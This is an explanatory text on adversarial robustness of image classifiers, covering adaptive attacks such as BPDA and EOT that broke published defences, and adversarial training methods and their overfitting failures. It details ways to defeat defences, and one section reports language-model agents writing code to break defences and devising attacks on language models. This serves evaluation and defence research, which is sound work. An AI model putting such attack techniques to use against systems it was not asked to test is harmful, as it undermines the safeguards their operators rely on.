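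Wang argues that comparisons remain fair because every network faces the same settings, which is reasonable for networks that respond to attacks in similar ways. But the new layer includes a discontinuous step that interferes with gradients, so an error of 0.5 points on the original networks is a poor guide to the error on the modified ones. Wang recognised the problem with gradients and added attacks on two substitute models. The reported gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 therefore depend mainly on how well those attacks suit the defence.

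## Designing an attack for a particular defence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, so a developer can build a defence, deliberately or by accident, on which all of them fail. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding the logits very finely hardly changes the network's answers but makes its gradient zero. Square, which doesn't use gradients, could still break this network, but random noise in the output scores would hamper it too. The maintainers of RobustBench invite adaptive attacks partly to keep new defences from over-adapting to AutoAttack.

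An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it and staying within the threat model. The work has four steps:

1. Write down everything the defence does between receiving an image and giving an answer, including preprocessing, random choices and any rule for rejecting images.
2. Find the steps that block or mislead the gradient, and work around them.
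3. Choose a loss whose maximum is a misclassification by the whole defence.
4. Attack simplified versions first, then the complete defence.

### What happened to 22 published defences

Two studies established the practice of designing an attack for a particular defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The paper distinguishes three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times,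 so backpropagation must pass through a very deep computation.

| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
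| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not refute the claims for the two forms of adversarial training. The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the datasets and budgets differ. Cascade adversarial training, for instance, kept only 15% accuracy at about half the usual budget, while ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% at that budget.

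Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented thirteen defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) without needing new techniques, although nearly all the defences came with an adaptive evaluation. Developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to cover different ideas rather than at random, but they dropped none after seeing how the attacks went.

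### Finding what blocks the gradient

The list of what a defence does should come from its code, because a paper may describe the idea and leave out the step that matters. One of the thirteen defences combined several networks through error-correcting codes, and its developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). They also reported nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier on this dataset could be that accurate. In the code, Tramèr and colleagues found a sigmoid function (which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1) followed by a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, a sequence that is numerically unstable. They removed the final sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on logits, and accuracy fell below 20%. They then aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per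 class, and kept the best point, which brought accuracy below 5%.

For every step on the list, the evaluator checks whether it has a derivative, whether that derivative is zero everywhere, and whether the step always gives the same output for the same input. The evaluator can also move an image a short way along the computed gradient, then further, and see whether the loss rises as expected from the gradient. If it rises only over a very small distance, the gradient is correct but useless to an attack that takes larger steps.

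Some defences do not block the gradient. One defence against ℓ0 attacks compressed each image with a Fourier-type transform and classified the reconstruction. Its developers tested it by computing attacks on the classifier alone and then compressing the attacked images. Because the compression was differentiable, Tramèr and colleagues could compute attacks on the compression and classifier together. Their median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

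### BPDA: a smooth stand-in on the way back

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, deals with steps that have no useful derivative. Suppose a defence first applies a preprocessing step g to the image and then classifies the result z = g(x). The evaluator picks a differentiable function s that behaves roughly like g. The attack runs the real g forwards, and uses the derivative of s only when it backpropagates. Combined with PGD, the update is

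xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( Jₛ(xₜ)ᵀ ∇_z L(z, y) ) ), with z = g(xₜ),

where Jₛ is the matrix of derivatives of s, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in PGD. Many defences try to clean an image without changing it much, so g(x) is close to x. The identity function s(x) = x is then a good stand-in, Jₛ disappears from the formula, and the attack applies the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image directly to the original one.

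Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A value of 0.62 becomes 0.6, and small changes to it have no effect, so the true derivative of the rounding step is zero. The attack instead treats rounding as the identity function when it computes the gradient. If the classifier's loss rises with the rounded value, the attack keeps increasing the original value. A budget of 8/255 lets it reach 0.651, which rounds to 0.7. The classifier's input therefore changes by 0.1, more than three times the budget.

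Thermometer encoding is a more elaborate form of rounding. With ten levels, it turns 0.66 into 1111110000, where the k-th digit is 1 if the value exceeds k/10. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA, replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1), on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to zero, compared with 50% under the developers' own attack at the same budget. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Its developers had trained it on examples from their weaker attack, which left it vulnerable to BPDA.

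BPDA must use the defence's real non-differentiable step, g, on the forward pass and substitute the differentiable approximation, s, only on the backward pass. Replacing g with s on both passes made the attack many times less effective on some defences and useless on others. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are approximate.

A stand-in must resemble the step it replaces, and some steps have no suitable stand-in. One defence rejected images that needed too many attack steps to change the network's answer, and images whose output changed too much under random noise. To attack it, its developers wrote a loss with four terms and used BPDA for two of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example, then used binary search along the straight line back to the original image to find a point that passed both checks. This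 search needed no gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the defence detected none of the attacks.

For defences that run an optimisation loop g on each image, Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable. The evaluator looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(v)) = h(v), and searches over v instead of over pixels. The attack then doesn't have to differentiate through the loop. BPDA can also avoid this differentiation. The PixelDefend paper, which proposed cleaning images with a generative model, claimed 46% accuracy and dismissed an end-to-end attack because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%.

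### EOT: averaging over the defence's random choices

If a defence makes random choices, a gradient from one run describes a network that will not exist on the next run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n independent draws r₁ to rₙ of the randomness:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f_rᵢ(xₜ), y) ) ),

where f_rᵢ is the defended network with its random choices fixed to rᵢ. The attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the values the defence will draw. Suppose the true average slope for one pixel value is 0.2 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the correct sign about 58% of the time, and the average of 40 draws about 90%.

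Athalye and colleagues needed only ten random draws per step to reduce accuracy to 0% under stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Another defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its developers considered an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible", and their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Expectation over transformation (EOT) left 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the defence misclassified it all ten times.

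A defence can require both tools. ME-Net deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image and then classifies it. Tramèr and colleagues tested one version with ordinary training and one with adversarial training:

| Attack on ME-Net | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, 200 steps | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA with EOT, 40 draws per step | 15% | 32% |

Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture more than 40%, so ME-Net had made it less robust.

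Against a randomised defence, the averaging has to take place inside the attack. Mixup Inference blends each image with randomly chosen others. Its original evaluation ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. An average of failed perturbations usually fails too. Tramèr and colleagues instead backpropagated through the whole set of blended images at each step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence. The same idea helps with deterministic networks whose loss surface is extremely jagged. Averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the image reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

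Randomness also complicates the scoring. One generative classifier misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time when Tramèr and colleagues submitted them repeatedly. An attacker who may resubmit an image can keep doing so until such an error occurs. Evaluators therefore have to specify in the threat model how many attempts the attacker gets.

### A loss whose maximum is a misclassification

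Even a perfect optimiser will fail if the loss can rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. The developers of a defence called asymmetrical adversarial training tested it with a loss that was not consistent. The defence trains one detector per class, and one version picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. To attack this version, the developers maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the scores for a cat picture are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. A change to the picture that adds 4 to every score raises this loss from 1 to 5, but the answer is still "cat". The difference between the dog and cat scores stays at −2, so a loss based on that difference would not have risen.

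Another version has a separate classifier, and rejects the image if the detector for the predicted class gives a low score. Here Tramèr and colleagues used a targeted loss in two stages. For a target class t, with classifier logits z and detector scores h, they maximised

z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i

until it exceeded a small margin κ, and from then on maximised h_t. The attack thus spends no effort on detectors that have no influence on the outcome. They ran it once for each wrong class and kept the best result. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for this version, and from 55% to 37% for the version without a classifier.

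Detectors often depend on peculiarities of standard attacks. PGD tends to produce images on which the network is unusually confident, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label. A defence called *The Odds are Odd* measured how much the logits moved under noise, and its developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image x_t from another class and minimised

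‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

so that the attacked image got the same logits as an innocent one. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. After they applied EOT to this same loss, it caught none. The developers had also tried EOT, but with the standard PGD loss, which still produced suspiciously high confidence.

Attacking a defence that changes the training loss requires similar care. One network classified images by the nearest of ten fixed points in its feature space. Its largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so cross-entropy gave attacks a poor gradient. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Minimising the distance from the image's features to each wrong class's point lowered it to under 0.5%.

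### From parts to the whole, and transfer

An attack on a complex defence can fail for many reasons, so it helps to start with a simpler version. The evaluator can switch off the detector, fix the random seed or attack a single component, then add the rest back once the simple attack works. The generative classifier mentioned above used three networks, four scoring terms and a detector. Only one of the four terms differed much between classes. PGD on that term alone brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the detector caught only 20% of these images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the classifier worked on features from an ordinary network, and altering an image so that its features matched those of an image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

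The simplest version of an attack may be enough. An ensemble of networks trained to disagree with one another had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 reduced it to 10%. With three repetitions, it fell to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced it to 0%.

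Removing components also shows where any robustness comes from. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier without its preprocessing, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had evidently made the classifier itself slightly robust. The final test must still run the complete defence with its original settings, because an image that fools a simplified version may not fool the complete one.

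The evaluator can also use a simplified version for a transfer attack, computing adversarial images on a copy without the defence and submitting them to the defended network. This works best if the copy has the same weights. A transfer attack reduced the accuracy of the neural ODE network on RobustBench to 64.20%, below the 66.56% of the network it was built from. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

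BPDA with the identity function resembles a transfer attack but has the advantage of running the real defence at every step and computing the next gradient from the result. A transfer attack is still worth running because it takes little compute and can expose gradient masking. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, for example, scored 80% under its developers' white-box attack but 67% under images transferred from another network, which should have been the weaker test.

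### MeanSparse on the leaderboard

The two MeanSparse networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard show how an adaptive attack can reverse a small gain. Both started as adversarially trained networks. MeanSparse replaces feature values inside the network that are close to their average with that average, and leaves other values unchanged. This is meant to remove small variations that an attacker could exploit and the classifier hardly needs. But the derivative is zero within the flattened range, as in the rounding example, so a gradient attack receives no signal from those features unless it uses BPDA to restore it.

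The RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 has a third such network. The evaluators attacked all three with both versions of APGD, combined with BPDA.

| Network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

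Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to add 1.57, 1.01 and 2.11 percentage points to the robust accuracy of three base networks. Under the adapted attack, the networks with MeanSparse scored 0.61, 2.13 and 0.42 points below their bases. These results remove the evidence for a gain, but they are weaker evidence that MeanSparse does harm, because all the figures are upper bounds and the evaluators had no special reason to look for new attacks on the base networks. The drop of 2.13 points is the strongest evidence of harm. Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases, so it did not reveal the problem.

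### Automated attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each has to suit its defence. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving 75 defences to language-model agents that can read a defence's code and write new code to break it. Their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defences and 37% of those in real research code.

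In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose the defences. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that were clearly relevant, varied and had public code. Most of the code still did not run after several hours of work on each, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The other 24 defences came from a Google self-study course, which used published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

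The benchmark gives an agent the code, a working version of the defence, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and the agent must return altered images. The agent first runs the defence, then makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and extends this to a multi-step attack. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. This criterion is simple to check but imperfect. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 87.14% on unaltered images and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack would narrowly miss the 43.57% threshold for breaking it. Because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained defences, a score of 100% may be impossible.

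Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, broke 11 of the 51 research defences. It got 31 of them running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and completed FGSM on 13. Half of its 40 failures therefore came at the first step, before gradients mattered. None of the models tested in that version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that release lacked. The agents never found the right fix when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction.

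Newer models did better on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the research defences, while Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, broke 79% and 30%. Nobody appears to have published a run with a later model, and the logs in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 37% therefore dates from mid-2025 and is probably well below what current agents can do. In *Claudini*, agents such as Claude Code and Codex devised white-box attack algorithms that beat published ones, though against language models. Adding an agent to an evaluation is cheap, since the 2025 tests cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the defence on the altered images, but an agent may fail simply because a library is outdated.

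### When to stop

Because one successful attack is enough to break a defence, a defender has to show that no attack works. Failed attacks cannot prove this, however many are tried, so an evaluator needs reasons for stopping that others can examine.

The easiest case is a defence that adds a component to an existing network. If an attack lowers accuracy to that of the network without the component, as happened with Mixup Inference, it has refuted the claimed benefit. A stronger attack could only show that the component makes the network less robust.

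If an attack leaves accuracy above zero, the evaluator has to argue that the attack is close to the best possible. Tramèr and colleagues did this for asymmetrical adversarial training, whose accuracy they had reduced to 11% and 37%. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. Its detectors responded to recognisable features of the objects, as other robust networks do. The attack was also simple, which left less room for programming errors and wasted effort. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. This check rules out too little computation as the reason the attack did no better, but it cannot reveal a badly chosen loss, because accuracy also levels off when an attack takes more steps on the wrong loss.

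An evaluator should not declare a defence robust because the computing budget was too small to break it. Athalye and colleagues point out that if an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, the first is no more robust. An evaluator who runs out of time should report the result as incomplete. Any later change to the defence calls for a new adaptive attack, because the old one was designed for the earlier version.

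A failed adaptive attack is stronger evidence of robustness when its designer had a clear idea of how the defence might fail and tested that idea separately. The evidence is stronger still when independent researchers have tried to break the defence for years, as they have with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues in 2018, and RobustBench now lists 44.04%, a small decline compared with the collapse of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other threat models. The evidence is still only that attacks at a stated norm and budget have failed, and ruling out attacks that nobody has thought of requires a proof.

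## Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training replaces the images used in ordinary training with adversarial examples, computed afresh against the network as it currently stands. Goodfellow and colleagues generated theirs with a single FGSM step. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead and wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss for an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class keeps a probability above one half under every permitted change, and no attack within the budget can succeed on that image.

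Lowering the worst-case loss by gradient descent requires its gradient with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that, for continuously differentiable functions, this equals the gradient of the loss at the worst δ, with δ held fixed. The trainer can therefore compute an attacked image and train on it like any other. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold, because common network layers have discontinuous derivatives and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments to justify the method despite this, and found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

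### The training loop and its cost

A typical set of choices for CIFAR-10 comes from Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images.
2. Attack them with PGD, using a random start, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, backpropagate to the weights and update them.
4. Discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch.
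5. Continue for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150.

The attack settings used in training have changed little. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255, and Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take ten in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, though they train over 100 epochs. On ImageNet they take only two steps, to save time. The attack needs no restarts during training because each image gets a new random start each epoch.

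Ordinary training needs one forward pass and one backward pass per batch. An attack with K steps adds K of each, so adversarial training needs K + 1 times as many passes, which is 11 times as many for ten steps and 8 times as many for seven.

Timings by Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, agree closely with this count. On one graphics card, an epoch took 104.9 seconds with seven PGD steps and 25.4 seconds with a single FGSM step. An epoch of "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, took 13.1 seconds. The ratios are 8.0 to 1.9 to 1, against 8 to 2 to 1 expected from the count. However, free training repeats each batch several times in a row and needs more epochs, so epoch times make it look faster than it is.

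### TRADES: separating two kinds of error

The loss above treats all errors under attack alike. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split them into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that a permitted change can move across the decision boundary. A network with 85% clean accuracy and 53% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 32%.

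Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

min_θ E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} D(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, D measures how much the network's output on the attacked image x′ differs from its output on the original. Implementations normally use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, Σₖ pₖ(x) ln(pₖ(x)/pₖ(x′)). The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts.

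The cat picture from earlier has logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0 for frog, which an attack changes to 1.4, 1.6 and 0. The loss on the original picture is 0.41, and the KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.15. With β = 1 the total is 0.56, and most of it comes from the loss on the original. With β = 6 the total is 1.30, and about two thirds of it comes from the KL divergence. Ordinary adversarial training would use only the loss on the attacked picture, which is 0.90.

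The attack in TRADES maximises D, so it needs no label. D and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so Zhang and colleagues first add a tiny random change and then take ten PGD steps. The weight update uses both the original and the attacked image, which requires roughly one more forward and backward pass than ordinary PGD training.

Raising β buys robustness with clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, under a 20-step PGD attack:

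| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, so the trade-off depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues chose β = 6 for their main CIFAR-10 network.

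TRADES is based on an upper bound on robust error that Zhang and colleagues prove only for problems with two classes. They extend the loss to ten classes as a heuristic.

### MART, weight perturbation and the decoupled loss

Like TRADES, MART compares the network's outputs on the original and attacked images, but it gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong. It multiplies each image's KL term by one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct class on the original image, so the weight is 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 0.8 when it is 0.2. MART also computes its classification loss on the attacked image, whereas TRADES uses the original.

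Adversarial weight perturbation uses the same loss function but perturbs the weights as well as the images. After computing the attacked images, it looks for a small change to the weights that raises the loss further, computes the training gradient at these altered weights, and applies that gradient to the original ones. This favours weights for which the loss stays low under small changes, which tends to narrow the gap in performance between training and test images. One such step per batch raises the number of paired forward and backward passes from 11 to 12.

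The decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss changes the KL term itself. The KL divergence produces the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses, a weighted squared difference between logits and a cross-entropy with probabilities as labels. Separating the two lets a trainer adjust each one. The method allows gradients that the usual set-up can block to pass through the squared term. It also takes the weights in that term from averages over each class, because the prediction for a single image may be wrong.

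Luo and colleagues trained two of these methods under one protocol on a WideResNet-28-10. MART reached 82.99% clean accuracy and 50.67% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and weight perturbation reached 82.67% and 51.90%. Robust accuracy on training and test images differed by 9.5 points for MART and 6.9 for weight perturbation, which is designed in a way that should narrow this gap. Both methods were baselines for a rival method, so the scores may not show them at their best. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 56.17% for weight perturbation on a slightly deeper network.

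### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, so practitioners train for as long as they can afford. Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate and then declined to 48.6% by the end. Over the same period the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

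| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best epoch | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The "best epoch" is the one with the highest robust accuracy. On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly after that epoch while robust accuracy fell by more than six points. Choosing a version of the network by clean accuracy alone would therefore have meant keeping a less robust one.

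The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means attacking some held-out images after each epoch and keeping the weights that did best on them. Choosing by test accuracy would leak information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images instead. With a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the epoch that did best on the test set itself.

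Other standard methods of reducing overfitting did worse on their own. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 51.2% with cutout (masking a patch of each image), 50.9% with mixup (blending pairs of images) and 44.8% with stronger weight decay. Lowering the learning rate more gradually only smoothed the robust accuracy curve and reduced its peak. Wider networks were more robust throughout training, but their robust accuracy still declined after its peak.

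Much of TRADES's apparent lead over the original PGD training came from stopping at the right time. With the same architecture and attack, PGD training stopped at its best epoch reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. The public TRADES code stops one epoch after its first drop in the learning rate, almost exactly at the peak. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end of a longer schedule, it fell to 49.4%.

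Weight averaging is the other common remedy. The trainer keeps a running average w̄ of the weights w and updates it to τw̄ + (1 − τ)w after each batch. With τ = 0.9995, the average reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates. This requires no extra passes through the network. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.49% with it. The protocol already picks the best epoch on validation images, so averaging improved on early stopping alone.

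Averaging the weights of networks can fail when they contain batch normalisation layers, as many do. These layers rescale their inputs using stored statistics, and the statistics stored for one set of weights may not suit the averaged weights. Pan's averaged networks scored no better than chance until Pan recomputed these statistics using 4,096 training images.

### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

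A single FGSM step would cut the cost from 11 pairs of passes to two. For years researchers thought this did not work, because networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD. Wong and colleagues found that it can work if the step starts from a random point within the budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
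|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Part of the speed is unrelated to the attack. All six runs used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which shortens training to 30 or 40 epochs. With the same accelerations, one-step training took less than a fifth of the time of PGD training. It was also 4.6 points less robust in Wong and colleagues' own table, although they describe it as just as effective.

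Adversarial training produces real robustness, at least on a small scale. Wong and colleagues could compute exact robust accuracy for small MNIST networks at a perturbation budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

The two rows with 0.00% are examples of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Within an epoch or two, accuracy under PGD collapses to about zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. The network has learned to resist the points that a single step reaches, most of them at the edge of the budget, but has become vulnerable between those points and the original image. Against collapsed networks, PGD tended to settle on smaller changes, inside the permitted region. FGSM then fails at the inner maximisation, so the network is in effect training on harmless images.

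The two kinds of overfitting look different in the training curves. In robust overfitting, accuracy under the attack used in training declines slowly over many epochs, but only on images outside the training set. Catastrophic overfitting is sudden, and a stronger attack reveals it even on training images. Wong and colleagues therefore ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy dropped sharply. Avoiding one problem does not prevent the other. When Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting disappeared, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2% by the end of training.

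Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training examples more varied. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this with a modified form of PGD training and concluded that variety was not crucial. Its explanation is that a random start makes the total change shorter on average, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. At larger budgets even the shorter change is too long, and the collapse returns. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead emphasises recovery from collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training without a random start collapsed several times but still ended up robust if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

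A random start alone often only postpones the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a delay from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several later methods that go further. N-FGSM starts from stronger noise and leaves out the projection. GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradients at the original and altered images point in different directions. FGSM-MEP bases its starting point on the perturbations from earlier epochs.

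### Weight drift and a guard against it

These remedies change the attack or the loss. Pan looked at the weights instead, retraining a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saving both the current and the averaged weights every 100 batches. The collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. PGD accuracy with the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

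Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along any path, but on the paths from after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so gradient descent does little to bring them back.

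The collapse can be detected shortly before it happens, because the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. Checking once per epoch is too infrequent to catch this drop. Checking with too few PGD steps can be worse than not checking, because accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse. Monitoring with ten steps is safer.

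Pan's remedy, called a guard, measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images after each epoch. If this accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the guard replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. It makes at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. The 8-point threshold is based on observed runs. Healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best accuracy, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below it.

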